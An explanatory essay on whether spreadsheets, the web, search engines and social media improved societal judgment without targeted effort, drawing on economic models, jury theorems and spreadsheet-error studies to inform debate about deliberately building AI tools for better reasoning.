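# Did Earlier Information Technologies Improve Society's Judgment Without Anyone Aiming at It?

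## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer?

Spreadsheets, the web, search engines and social media are **general information technologies**, meaning that each made information easier to get or calculations easier to do for almost any purpose. A hospital accountant and a football coach can use the same spreadsheet program, and the people who wrote it didn't need to know anything about hospitals or football. From the late 1970s onwards, these technologies spread one after another into most offices and then onto most people's phones. They clearly made many tasks quicker, but it is less clear whether they improved **societal judgment**, which is how accurate the beliefs, forecasts and decisions of a society's voters, organisations, experts and governments are, given what people could have known at the time.

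The final clause of that definition matters. A government that stockpiles vaccine against an epidemic which never comes may have judged well, and a gambler who stakes a house on a rumour and wins has judged badly. But the clause has an awkward consequence, because cheap information raises the standard. A minister in 2015 who overlooked a figure that any search engine would have found in seconds judged worse than a minister in 1975 who missed the same figure because it sat in a foreign archive. So a society can get more right than it used to and still fall further short of what its tools allow. Lukas Finnveden, in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), makes the second complaint: people reason substantially less well than their technology permits, partly because political and self-serving incentives distort what they believe. (Forethought is a research group that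 studies the consequences of advanced AI.)

Interest in this history has grown because of AI. If cheap information and computation improved collective decisions without anyone aiming at it, general AI progress might do the same. If they did not, someone may have to build tools for better reasoning deliberately, and finish them before the decisions that need them. Finnveden estimates that the probability of an AI takeover would more than halve if people could form reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk. (Beliefs are well calibrated when people are right about as often as their confidence implies.) Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) grants that humanity has often muddled through before, but compares doing so again to opening the airlock on an unknown planet. Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) raises the hope that chatbots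 might restore a shared reality that the internet fractured. Brady and Finkel, in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, call the argument behind such hopes seductive but reject it.

### What markets will supply, and when

Everyone in this debate thinks the market will contribute something. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue for deliberate work but concede that market forces will create most valuable AI applications soon after they become feasible. They find it hard to imagine anyone making an important one arrive decades earlier.

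The case for simply waiting is stronger than that concession suggests, and Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) make it best in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*. They explain that companies may already have taken the best opportunities. A charity that funds a useful tool may only displace a firm that would have built it, so that progress returns to its old path once the funding stops. Automation may later make this year's painstaking work trivial to repeat, or the work may become obsolete, as earlier machine translation tools did when deep learning arrived. Finnveden adds what AI researchers call the "bitter lesson", that methods exploiting more computation tend to beat methods that build in human knowledge. On that view, many hand-made improvements to today's AI forecasters will not matter in a couple of years.

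But markets underfund some applications and take time to build others. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt guess that deliberate work could bring forward the most obviously lucrative applications by only weeks or months, but others by many months or even years. For example, Qureshi (2025) writes in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a profile for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that traders will pay for AI that forecasts markets, but there is much less money in building AI to forecast other things or to help people reason about ethics. Qureshi also points to COVID-19 vaccines, which arrived in late 2020 although scientists had proved the underlying mRNA technology in the mid-2000s. The example is a loose fit, since nobody could design a vaccine for a disease that did not yet exist, but it does illustrate how long it can take for a feasible technology to become a product.

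Gaining a few months might matter if AI is advancing quickly, because it could change the order in which things arrive. For example, a system for verifying treaties is worth more before a dangerous capability appears than after it. The effects may also compound. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* describes a loop in which better reasoning tools make it easier for people to recognise what would improve their reasoning further, and worse tools make it harder. Even people who accept all this disagree about how much to do. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt would have perhaps 30 per cent of the people who work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects) focus on such tools today. Qureshi would start with a few hundred people.

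Both expectations mostly concern the supply of tools rather than their use. Finnveden gives the example of judgmental forecasting, the practice of putting probabilities on future events and keeping score. Finnveden thinks many of its methods are useful, yet they have not "taken off". Finnveden guesses that good forecasting habits do not help newcomers enough to outcompete experienced professionals, who are slow to change their own habits. Finnveden thinks AI forecasters may have an easier time, because developers already score AI systems numerically and the systems will bring other advantages that give people reason to switch. That is a prediction, whereas we can study the gap between supply and use directly in the older technologies, because firms sold them or gave them away on an enormous scale.

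### The argument from the record

The argument for deliberate work goes as follows.

1. Spreadsheets, the web, search engines and social media made information and computation very much cheaper for voters, organisations, experts and governments.
2. Societal judgment improved little as a result, except where somebody worked to improve it.
3. Where judgment did improve a good deal, that work accounts for most of the improvement.
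4. General AI progress resembles the earlier technologies in the respects that explain premises 2 and 3.
5. So general AI progress, left to itself, will probably improve societal judgment little.
6. Some important decisions, including decisions about AI, will come before markets and slow adaptation can make up the shortfall.
7. So people who want those decisions to go well should build tools for better reasoning on purpose, and soon.

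The work in premises 2 and 3 is **targeted effort**, which people undertake to make beliefs or decisions more accurate rather than to make a technology cheaper, faster or more popular. A **default gain** is an improvement in judgment that follows from the spread of a general technology without targeted effort. In these terms, premise 2 is that default gains were small. Writing a checklist for catching errors in a spreadsheet's formulas is targeted effort, but making the spreadsheet recalculate faster is not. A search engineer who ranks reliable pages higher may want both accuracy and more users, so the classification depends on which result the engineer's employer measured and rewarded.

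Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. The argument depends most on premise 2, which a critic can attack by pointing to a few large default gains, without showing that everything got better. Premise 3 is a separate claim. If deliberate attempts to improve judgment also failed, the record would support neither optimism about AI nor step 7. Premise 4 depends on what sort of thing AI is. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* groups large models with writing, print and internet search, though none of those earlier technologies could draft or check an argument. Premise 6 is a forecast about the pace of AI and does not depend on the record.

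The inference to step 5 treats the earlier technologies as a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will turn out. There are only four cases, and they are not independent, since search engines and social media were both built on the web. An optimist can also keep premises 1 and 4 but replace premise 2 with the claim that default gains were large, from which it follows that AI will probably bring large gains by default too.

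The pioneers promised a great deal, but they did not expect all of it to happen by default. Douglas Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, set out to make people better able to approach, understand and solve complex problems, and named diplomats and executives among those who would benefit. He wanted to improve a whole system, made up of a trained person together with artifacts, language and methods, in which the computer was only one part. He warned that getting the new techniques accepted for society's most critical problems might become the hardest problem of all. He ended the report with a call for targeted effort, asking researchers and their funders to create a discipline for augmenting human intellect. By the 1990s, hopes for the network itself were higher. Al Gore (1994), then US Vice-President, told a telecommunications conference in Buenos Aires that citizens were like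 the processors of a parallel computer, each solving a small piece of the problem, and foresaw "a new Athenian Age of democracy" in the forums that a global network would create. But he also said that networks would be useless if people could not understand how to use them. Four years after releasing the web, Tim Berners-Lee (1995) wrote in *Hypertext and Our Collective Destiny* only that "maybe we may yet learn" to grow in wisdom from the great record now at everyone's fingertips.

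### Access, knowledge and decisions

In the winter of 2009–10 the Pew Internet Project and Elon University asked 895 people, many of them internet specialists, to choose between two statements about the year 2020. *Does Google Make Us Stupid?*, by Anderson and Rainie, reports that 76 per cent chose the hopeful one, which predicted that people with unprecedented access to information would "become smarter and make better choices". PBS NewsHour's *Will Google Make Us Smarter?* reports that 21 per cent disagreed. The respondents had selected themselves, so the figures are weak evidence of what experts in general believed. The wording is more revealing, because anyone who agreed had to accept both that access to information would increase people's knowledge and that this knowledge would improve their decisions.

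Access to information, knowledge and good judgment are different things, and researchers measure them differently. They can measure access by prices, connections and the time it takes to find a fact, and knowledge by giving people a quiz. To measure how well people decide, they have to compare people's choices with the alternatives open to them, or their forecasts with events. This takes far more work, so people may be tempted to rely on the easier measures instead. According to *The Internet and Epistemic Agency*, people in the early days of digital technology generally assumed that more accessible information meant more widespread knowledge, and misinformation has since tempered their optimism.

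Better access to information may not increase knowledge, and more knowledge may not improve decisions. A voter can have the whole national budget on a phone and never open it, or know the deficit to the nearest billion and still choose a candidate for his looks. Decisions can also improve while knowledge declines. One respondent to the Pew survey, the Dutch futurist Marcel Bullinga, expected people to lose skills such as reading paper maps but to get better at choosing a mortgage that suited them and not the bank. On a quiz, that would count as a loss. Other respondents doubted that access would increase knowledge without help. Axel Bruns, a media scholar, wrote that the internet does not automatically make anyone smarter and that much depends on whether people's media skills catch up. Howard Rheingold, a writer on technology, expected no improvement unless people learned "the ropes", and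 was not hopeful about the schools.

### How to tell whether a technology made the difference

The simplest evidence is a trend, which compares judgment before and after a technology spread. Trends can cover whole societies over long periods, but many other things change over the same years, including schooling, the age of the population and the news business. The problems people have to judge change too. Engelbart believed in 1962 that the complexity of human problems was growing faster than population or output. If forecasters in 2015 did as well on hard questions as their predecessors did on easy ones, the trend would look flat even though judgment had improved.

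In an experiment, researchers use a lottery to decide who gets the technology. Because only chance separates the two groups, a difference between them that is too large to be luck must come from the technology. Experiments are limited mainly by their scale. They tend to last weeks and to use volunteers and small tasks. A person who gives up social media for a month still lives among friends, journalists and politicians who use it, so the comparison leaves out any effect social media had on them.

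A natural experiment lies somewhere between. Chance or geography gives some people a technology earlier than others, and researchers compare how the two groups change. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that flat towns get broadband three years before hilly ones. Over those years the average score on a quiz about public affairs rises from 50 to 58 in the flat towns and from 52 to 57 in the hilly towns. The estimated effect of broadband is the difference between the two changes:

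(58 − 50) − (57 − 52) = 3 points.

The subtraction removes anything that changed scores equally in both kinds of town, such as an exciting election. It relies on the assumption that, without broadband, scores in both would have risen by the same amount. It also removes some effects of the web that should be counted, because they reached readers in every town. Any change in how well national newspapers reported politics is an example.

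Even a flawless estimate of this kind would not settle premise 2. Suppose residents of the flat towns gained their 3 points by reading a fact-checking site that a charity had built to correct false beliefs. The gain required both broadband and the charity's targeted effort, and there may be no sensible way to divide the credit between them. The definition of a default gain avoids this problem by counting only what the flat towns would have gained from broadband if the charity had never built its site. To estimate that, researchers need to know what people did with the connection as well as who had one.

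## Why might cheaper information fail to improve decisions?

There are serious arguments that cheaper information should improve decisions. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg counted the web and e-mail "among the most powerful kinds of cognitive enhancement software". *The Internet as Cognitive Enhancement* (Voinea, Vică and colleagues, 2020) sets out their two reasons: computers can do things far beyond what a brain can do alone, and a network lets people everywhere pool their knowledge and correct one another's errors. Voinea and colleagues reject the conclusion. But a theorem also supports the optimistic view, and it makes it easier to see where any failure to improve decisions must come from.

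### When free information cannot hurt

Suppose an engineer at a dam has to decide each evening whether to open the gates. The gates should be open if a storm is coming and shut if it isn't, and the two possible mistakes are equally bad. Storms come on 30 nights in 100. Without a forecast, the engineer does best to leave the gates shut every night, which is the right decision on 70 nights in 100.

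The engineer now gets a free forecast that is right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not a storm comes. It predicts 24 of the 30 storms and gives 14 false alarms on the 70 calm nights. A storm therefore follows 24 of its 38 warnings, which is often enough to justify opening the gates. An engineer who follows the forecast is right on 80 nights. A forecast that is right only 60 per cent of the time predicts 18 storms and gives 28 false alarms. A storm follows 18 of those 46 warnings, so the engineer should ignore them and is right on 70 nights, the same as without a forecast.

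Blackwell's theorem generalises the example. Someone with only one source of information can sometimes reproduce a second source by discarding some of the first or adding random noise to it. For example, reversing the 80 per cent forecast on a random third of nights turns it into a 60 per cent forecast. According to the theorem, this is possible exactly when every decision-maker, whatever their prior beliefs and aims, can do at least as well on average with the first source as with the second. Blackwell (1953) proved this in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* without restricting the number of possible observations. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that one half of the proof is easy, because a person with the first source can always imitate a person with the second. Free extra information therefore never makes a decision-maker worse off on average, because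 they can ignore it.

The theorem assumes that a single person is deciding, that they know how reliable each source is and can absorb it without effort, and that nobody else changes their behaviour in response. An engineer who trusted the 60 per cent forecast and obeyed every warning would have 60 good nights instead of 70. The theorem also covers only information added to what the person already had. Tamuz (2026), in *The Value and Cost of Information*, notes that Blackwell's ranking is partial, so for many pairs of sources neither ranks above the other. If a social media feed replaces a newspaper, each will usually contain something that the other lacks. The theorem then does not establish which is better, and some decisions may improve while others get worse.

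### Too much to read

The economist Herbert Simon argued in 1971 that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Most of the burden therefore falls on readers, not publishers. In the essay, quoted at length in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), Simon compares this to lettuce becoming scarce as rabbits multiply. Jonaityte and Warglien's *Attention and Organizations* begins from the same remark and examines how a firm's control systems and incentives direct what its members notice.

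Scarce attention can turn a gain in information into a loss. Suppose a manager has an hour a day for reports, and each takes ten minutes. Six reports arrive, three of them useful, and the manager reads them all. Cheap computing then raises the number to sixty, of which nine are useful. The manager still has time for six and cannot tell which are useful without reading them, so the expected number of useful reports read is

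6 × 9/60 = 0.9.

The office now produces three times as many useful reports, but the manager reads less than a third as many as before. Blackwell's theorem does not apply, because the manager would have to recognise the extra reports before ignoring them.

A perfect filter would let the manager read six useful reports a day, twice as many as at the start, so the effect of cheap information depends heavily on the filter. Simon concluded that a new computer or department saves an organisation's attention only if it takes in more information than it puts out. Markets supply filters such as search engines, but Voinea and colleagues object that the large platforms rank material to hold users' interest and sell advertising, whereas librarians classified it by subject. They add that most web pages look roughly alike, which gives readers fewer clues about which to trust. Simon was less worried, because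 he thought people had always lived among fast talkers and had developed defences, such as his father's rule never to sign anything in the presence of a salesman. That rule helps only when people can tell they are dealing with a salesman.

### Why a voter might not bother

Even a good filter does little for people who have no reason to use it. Downs (1957) argued in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* that most voters are in this position. Suppose one party would leave a voter £5,000 better off than the other would, and the voter has one chance in a million of deciding the election. Voting for the right party is then worth £5,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or half a penny. If finding out which party that is used to take ten hours in a library and now takes ten minutes on a phone, those ten minutes are still worth far more than half a penny. Downs also noted that even free data take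 time to absorb. All voters would benefit from a well-informed electorate, but each would get that benefit without becoming informed themselves.

The calculation assumes, as Downs's model does, that voters are selfish. If the right party would bring the same £5,000 to each of 50 million citizens, one chance in a million of electing it is worth £250,000 to the country, and a public-spirited voter has good reason to spend an evening reading. Downs also allowed for people who enjoy politics, expect a very close result, or want to persuade other voters or lobby the government. Cheaper information helps all of them. Everyone else depends on what Downs called the stream of "free" information, such as the newspaper at the barber's and the radio in the car. A new technology can still affect these voters by changing what the stream contains.

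*Would Rational Voters Acquire Costly Information?* (Martinelli, 2003) describes a more hopeful possibility. In its model, voters choose between two alternatives, and each can acquire a signal that is right with probability ½ + *x*, with effort that rises with *x*. As the electorate grows, each voter acquires less information. But if the first small amount takes almost no effort, the growing number of voters can make up for how little each of them knows. In a very large electorate with almost no committed partisans, where each voter values the right result at 1 and counts the effort as *x*² on the same scale, the majority chooses correctly about 74 per cent of the time. Martinelli's formula implies that cutting the effort to a tenth would raise this to about 96 per cent. But if even the first small amount takes noticeable effort, voters in a large electorate acquire no information and the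 result is no better than a coin toss. So making information easier to get could greatly improve election results without anyone aiming at it, even though individual voters would do almost as badly on a quiz as before.

### One hundred and one voters

Martinelli's result requires voters to make their mistakes independently. The same assumption lies behind the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes such results as the technical core of arguments that democracies tend to decide well. Suppose 101 people vote on a question with two possible answers, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, whatever the others do. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are, which has probability

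Σ C(101, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(101−*k*), summed from *k* = 51 to 101, ≈ 0.98.

If all 101 voters adopt the answer of a website that is right 65 per cent of the time, each voter improves by five percentage points. But the voters are now right or wrong together, so the majority is also right only 65 per cent of the time.

Suppose instead that each voter copies the website only with probability *q* and otherwise judges alone. Each voter is then right with probability *q* + 0.6(1 − *q*) when the website is right, and 0.6(1 − *q*) when it is wrong. If *q* is 20 per cent, these probabilities are 68 and 48 per cent. The majority is almost certain to be right when the website is right, and has about a 34 per cent chance of being right when the website is wrong. Overall, the majority is right with probability 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.34, or about 77 per cent.

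| Chance that a voter copies the website | Each voter is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 98% |
| 10% | 60.5% | 93% |
| 20% | 61% | 77% |
| 33% | 61.7% | 66% |
| 100% | 65% | 65% |

Most of the harm to the vote has occurred by the time a third of the voters copy a website. In a very large electorate, once more than one in six copy it, the people who judge for themselves can no longer outvote it when it is wrong. Yet a researcher who tested the voters individually would record an improvement with each increase in copying.

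The harm comes from voters sharing a source, not from relying on one. If each voter consulted a different website, and each website was independently right 65 per cent of the time, the majority would be right about 99.9 per cent of the time. If the voters were divided roughly equally among five such websites, the figure would be about 76 per cent. A shared source can also be good enough to justify the risk. If everyone copied an encyclopedia that was right 99 times in 100, they would do slightly better than the independent crowd. Cato and Inoue point out in *Are Good Leaders Truly Good?* that the jury theorem can fail precisely because an opinion leader is reliable. Sensible voters are most tempted to copy a leader who is usually right.

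The 98 per cent figure doesn't describe politics before the web either. Voters in 1975 shared a few television channels and newspapers, so their mistakes were far from independent. The web multiplied the number of sources, but search engines and viral posts sent many people to the same ones. We can't determine from the theorem which effect was larger.

### Hearing from people who agree

Having many sources does not help much if the listener hears an unrepresentative selection of them. Suppose a woman wonders whether a new policing policy has reduced crime, and starts at even odds. If the policy works, 60 per cent of people will have noticed an improvement in their own street, and if it doesn't, 40 per cent will have. Each favourable report should multiply her odds that the policy works by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each unfavourable report should divide them by 1.5. Five of each would return her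 to even odds.

Suppose instead that she posts a favourable remark about the policy online, and ten people reply that they have noticed the same thing. If she treats them as a fair sample, her odds that the policy works rise to 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, and she becomes 98 per cent confident. A criminologist then shows her evidence ten times as likely to turn up if the policy has failed. Her odds fall to about 5.8 to 1, but she is still 85 per cent confident that it works. After the balanced reports, the same evidence would have lowered her confidence to 9 per cent. A neighbour who began with an unfavourable remark could become just as sure that the policy has failed.

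Nobody in this story lies, and the woman's arithmetic is correct, but she misjudges how the reports reached her. People who agree are more likely to reply whether or not the policy works, so ten such replies are much weaker evidence than ten answers from strangers chosen at random. The engineer at the dam knew how often the forecast was right, whereas the woman overestimates how much she can learn from the replies.

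She could correct for this, but people often don't, partly because they go online for company as well as for facts. The internet made both easier to find, and the people whose company we enjoy tend to share our opinions. Families and neighbourhoods always filtered what people heard, but they offered less choice of company. Seeking out opponents takes effort and may strain friendships, while a false belief about policing does little harm to the person who holds it. Most parents, however, will check the dose of a child's medicine whatever their friends say, because a mistake could do serious harm.

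### Rivals with the same tools

The selection described so far is accidental, but some people select facts on purpose. Downs noted that persuaders have no interest in reducing uncertain voters' uncertainty for its own sake, so they supply only the facts that help their own side. They can mislead voters this way without saying anything false. Because persuasion takes money, people with more money gain more than their share of political influence.

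Cheap computation makes selection easier. Suppose a lobbyist wants to show that a worthless subsidy creates jobs, and that any one analysis has a 5 per cent chance of showing a benefit by luck. When each analysis takes a month of clerical work, the lobbyist runs one and usually gets nothing to publish. A spreadsheet makes it easy to run twenty. If the twenty are independent, the chance that at least one shows a benefit is

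1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64 per cent.

Suppose a lobbyist has twenty studies and publishes only the one that supports his case. A reader who knows about the other nineteen will give it little weight. But a reader who merely suspects selective publication will also discount honest studies, and may learn nothing from either the lobbyist's study or the honest ones.

Opponents can use a spreadsheet too, and may find the flaw in an afternoon. Whether public judgment improves then depends on whether claims have become easier to check than to produce, and on whether anyone has a reason to check them. A rival firm that stands to lose the subsidy has a reason, but an ordinary taxpayer whose share of the bill might be a few pence does not.

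### Knowing who will win

Information can also be accurate, reach the people who want it and still leave a society no richer. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, imagined a community that trades claims to next year's corn. Every member will have 200 units if the weather is good and 80 if it is bad. A member who secretly learns that the weather will be good can sell their claims to bad-weather corn, which only they know are worthless, and buy claims to 133 more units of good-weather corn. The harvest is no larger, so the profit comes entirely from the other traders. If everyone learned the news together, prices would change and each person would end up with the same amount of corn as without it. Hirshleifer concluded that the community should pay nothing for the forecast.

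In some cases, people should be better off without information, because it can stop them from insuring each other. Suppose two farmers live in neighbouring valleys, and rain will fall on one valley or the other with equal probability. The farmer who gets the rain will harvest 100 sacks and the other none. Before they know where it will fall, both are glad to sign an agreement to share, which guarantees each of them 50. If a perfect forecast arrives before they sign, the total harvest will be the same, but the lucky farmer will refuse to share and the other may go hungry.

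These results change once people can act on what they learn. If the farmers hear the forecast in time to plant in the valley that will get the rain, they may harvest more. Hirshleifer agreed that public information is valuable in such a world, but added that private rewards may still encourage too much research. His example was a horse race that costs $100 to run and teaches breeders something worth $5. Owners may pay for it together because each expects to win money from the others. Better forecasts of this sort count as more accurate beliefs, and so as an improvement in societal judgment, but they will not necessarily produce the better outcomes that people usually hope for from such an improvement.

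### Where the gains should appear

These mechanisms imply that decisions should improve in some places and not in others, so they can be tested against the record. If attention is the main limit, decisions should improve where a tool replaces a long search or calculation with a short answer, such as the monthly cost of a mortgage. They should improve less, or get worse, where it mainly gives people more to read. If Downs is right, people should make better choices when they bear the consequences themselves, as in taking a job or buying a car, although they may use the tool to save effort instead, as users did in some experiments with computer decision aids. Most people's knowledge of politics should change little, and the gap between enthusiasts and everyone else should widen. In Martinelli's model, elections can still improve if the technology makes it almost effortless to learn a little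 about politics and voters' mistakes stay independent of one another.

The jury theorem implies that individual and collective accuracy will sometimes move in opposite directions. Groups whose members consult different sources should gain most, while groups that come to share one mediocre source may become less accurate even as their individual members become more accurate. Choosing whose testimony to hear should do most harm on questions where people pick informants for their company and never find out that they were wrong, as in much of politics, and little harm where mistakes are soon obvious, as when a driver follows bad directions.

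Deliberate persuasion should matter little in weather forecasting, where hardly anyone profits from misleading the public, but a great deal in advertising and election campaigns. Hirshleifer's argument implies that cheaper information should help where people can use news to change what they produce or where they send their goods, as it has in some markets. The gains should be much smaller, relative to the money spent, where traders compete to learn the same news a moment before one another.

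Together, these mechanisms make cheaper information more likely to improve private, practical decisions with quick feedback than judgments on public questions where nobody suffers personally for being wrong. They do not predict how large any of the effects will be. Business computing is a fairly easy test for the claim that cheaper information improves decisions, since a firm that misjudges its costs loses its own money and usually finds out.

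## Did spreadsheets and business computing lead organisations to better decisions?

In the 1970s, a manager who wanted to know how a 5 per cent rise in wages would affect next year's profit usually had to wait while somebody reworked a ledger by hand or ran the figures on the firm's mainframe. VisiCalc, which Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston released for the Apple II in 1979, gave the answer at once. The user typed numbers and formulas into a grid, and when one number changed, the program recalculated every figure that depended on it. This made it easy to do **what-if analysis**, entering different assumptions or choices into a model of a business and comparing the predicted results. Lotus 1-2-3 and then Excel spread the practice to most offices.

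Caulkins, Morrison and Weidemann (2005), in *Spreadsheet Errors and Decision Making*, credit spreadsheets with "enormous contributions" to decision-making, because they made analysis faster and let many more people do it. They offer this as background, not as a finding, but it is reasonable to expect, since a manager who once had time to compare two plans could now compare fifty.

Comparing more plans helps only if the model and the assumptions are roughly right. Suppose a factory made 100 bicycles last month, and its manager expects orders for 110 this month. Changing output costs money, because it means hiring or overtime, and so does ending the month with too few or too many bicycles. If the manager raises output by *x* bicycles and the orders arrive as expected, let the cost be

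2*x*² + (10 − *x*)².

What-if analysis helps a manager find a good plan for a given forecast, but it doesn't improve the forecast. For example, a manager with a spreadsheet might try raising output by 0, 5 and 10, see costs of 100, 75 and 200, and choose 5. A few more tries would show that 3 is better still, at 67. But if only 104 orders arrive, fewer than forecast, raising output by 5 would cost 51, while leaving it unchanged would cost 16.

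### Feeling in control

*Overconfidence in What-if Analysis* (Davis, Kotteman and colleagues, 1996) summarises experiments that Davis and Kotteman published in 1994, in which people scheduled production for a simulated factory. Using a what-if analysis tool had no significant effect on the quality of their decisions, and they took significantly longer when they used it. Yet they rated it significantly more effective than deciding unaided.

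In another experiment, participants could consult a simple decision rule, a formula that turns current figures into a recommended plan. For the bicycle factory, the best such rule is to raise output by a third of the expected increase in orders, which minimises the cost above without trial and error. Using the experiment's powerful rule would have cut costs, but participants saw no significant difference in effectiveness between it and what-if analysis.

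The second result is more worrying for a real organisation. A tool that makes no difference only wastes some time, but managers who can't tell it apart from a better method have no reason to change. Davis and colleagues warn that people may harm their own performance by relying on what-if analysis to the exclusion of better tools. Experience won't necessarily correct them, even when a firm is losing its own money, because the bicycle manager will find out what this month cost but not what it would have cost under the rule.

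Davis and colleagues suggest two explanations for the misplaced confidence. In the 1970s, the psychologist Ellen Langer found that people who take an active part in a game of chance expect to do better at it, which she called the illusion of control. Typing scenarios into a model may have the same effect. Alternatively, people who have seen a model display many successful outcomes may think success more likely because they can imagine it more easily. Davis and colleagues proposed separating these explanations with an experiment in which some people would enter ten scenarios without seeing the results, while others would see the results without entering anything. Under either explanation, using the tool more increases confidence whether or not the tool helps. Experimenters have since found similar overconfidence among chatbot users.

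Scheduling a simulated factory is only one kind of decision, and an experiment that finds nothing significant may have missed a modest effect. Davis and colleagues cite other experiments of the period, in which computer aids sometimes improved decisions, sometimes made no detectable difference and sometimes did harm.

One of the most favourable studies is *Decision Support System Effectiveness* (Sharda, Barr and McDonnell, 1988). Students on a business strategy course played an executive decision-making game for eight weeks in teams of three. Teams in one section of the course had a decision support system, a program for analysing their options, and teams in the other did not. The teams with the system made significantly more effective decisions overall. They took longer at first, but this difference had disappeared after the third week. This suggests that a short experiment may capture the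 extra time people need while learning a tool and miss the benefit. The comparison was between two classes, though, so some of the difference in results may have come from other differences between the classes.

### Using the computer to save effort

Computers may also fail to improve decisions because people use them to finish sooner. Todd and Benbasat (1991), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Impact of Computer Based Decision Aids*, studied choices among alternatives that differ in several ways, such as flats to rent. Suppose flat A costs £1,190 a month, is 29 minutes from work and has 40 square metres, while flat B costs £1,210, is 10 minutes from work and has 60 square metres. A quick method, which psychologists call elimination by aspects, is to discard flats one feature at a time. Someone who starts by discarding every flat above £1,200 will never consider B. A more thorough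 method is to compare the flats on each feature, decide how much each difference matters and add up the results. Most people who did this would probably choose B, since the extra £20 a month buys 20 square metres and a much shorter journey.

A computer could make either method easier. In three experiments, Todd and Benbasat found that people given different kinds of help tended to adapt their method to the aid to reduce effort. In Todd's 1988 doctoral thesis, *An experimental investigation of the impact of computer based decision aids*, people had to choose from ten or twenty alternatives. Almost everyone with the aid used elimination by aspects, while people without it checked each alternative against a set of minimum standards. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much information they processed.

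*An experimental investigation of the relationship between decision makers, decision aids* (1993) measured the reduction in effort more directly, by having people think aloud as they chose. In two experiments, people with a decision aid used no more information in total than people without one. The aid did 25 to 40 per cent of the processing, and its users did correspondingly less. Designers of decision aids had traditionally assumed instead that people with more processing power would analyse problems in more depth.

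In the last experiment in Todd's thesis, the aid gave more help with the thorough method and less with elimination. There was some evidence that people will adopt a more thorough method if the aid makes it easy enough. So an aid is most likely to improve decisions when the better method also takes less effort. A designer who knows this can build such an aid, but would then be deliberately trying to improve decisions. The spreadsheet's designers made recalculation nearly effortless and left users to decide which assumptions to question and how to weigh the results.

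Saving effort is a benefit even when the decision stays the same. An analyst who finishes by lunchtime can spend the afternoon on a problem that nobody would otherwise have analysed, and the organisation as a whole may then make better decisions. Laboratory experiments cannot detect this benefit because all participants get the same number of problems.

### Ninety-four per cent

The spreadsheets that organisations use also contain mistakes. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports that in 14 laboratory studies, 967 people working alone built spreadsheets and made mistakes in an average of 3.9 per cent of cells. This rate is normal, since people usually make between one and five errors per hundred simple but non-trivial actions, such as writing a line of computer code. But a spreadsheet's final figure may depend on many cells. If each is wrong with probability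 *e*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* cells is wrong is 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*.

| Chance of an error in each cell | At least one error in 25 cells | At least one error in 100 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% |
| 1% | 22% | 63% |
| 3.9% | 63% | 98% |

Working spreadsheets are often much larger than this. After the energy company Enron collapsed, investigators obtained 9,120 of its spreadsheets that contained formulas. These had an average of about 2,200 formulas each, although many of the formulas would have been copies of one another.

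Panko also collected the results of 85 intensive inspections of spreadsheets in actual use. Most of the inspections took several days, and the inspectors found errors in 94 per cent of the spreadsheets. Commercial auditing firms did most of the inspections, and companies are more likely to pay for an audit when a spreadsheet is complicated or a lot depends on it, so the figure may be lower for ordinary spreadsheets. Caulkins and colleagues cite a review of a dozen studies that found errors in an average of 46 per cent of spreadsheets, though inspectors in such studies miss some errors.

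Checking spreadsheets helps less than people expect. In nine experiments with more than a thousand participants, people who inspected a spreadsheet found about 60 per cent of the errors. In one experiment, experienced developers looked for 14 planted errors. Fewer than 60 per cent of the developers caught even the easiest error, fewer than one in ten caught the three hardest, and nobody found all 14. Two inspectors who each had an independent 60 per cent chance of noticing an error would together catch it 84 per cent of the time, but errors that are hard for one inspector tend to be hard for the next. Software companies have long inspected code in teams because individuals miss so many errors. According to Panko, few organisations test their spreadsheets with similar care, because people remember the errors they fixed and never learn about the ones they missed.

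This evidence does not prove that organisations calculated more accurately on paper. Panko attributes the mistakes to people rather than the program, and a clerk with a ledger presumably made them at a similar rate, along with errors in addition. Spreadsheets did the addition automatically, but they also let people with no training in programming build models with thousands of formulas and reuse them for years. An organisation could therefore make fewer mistakes per calculation and still have more mistakes in the calculations behind each decision.

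### Why a wrong figure need not mean a wrong decision

Caulkins and colleagues investigated why disasters are not common if nearly every large spreadsheet is wrong and organisations rely on them constantly. They interviewed 45 executives, senior managers and analysts in business, government and non-profit organisations. All but one had come across errors in spreadsheets. Of the 44 whose views the researchers could classify, 25 were strongly concerned about the consequences. Another nine did not use spreadsheets in important decisions. The remaining ten did, and had seen errors, but were not especially worried.

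Some of them trusted a "sniff test", a quick look at the final figures to see whether they seemed reasonable. Almost everyone used it. Its defenders argued that an experienced manager will notice a result that is wildly wrong, and that a small error seldom matters. This argument has some merit. If a small mistake reverses the order of two projects worth £10.1 million and £10 million, the firm that picks the wrong one loses only £100,000.

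Others thought that errors did little damage because spreadsheets did not determine decisions. Many models only described a proposal, for example by setting out its budget, without recommending anything. When a spreadsheet did inform a decision, managers combined it with their experience and what other people told them. One finance executive called quantitative analysis only "the first 75% of a decision".

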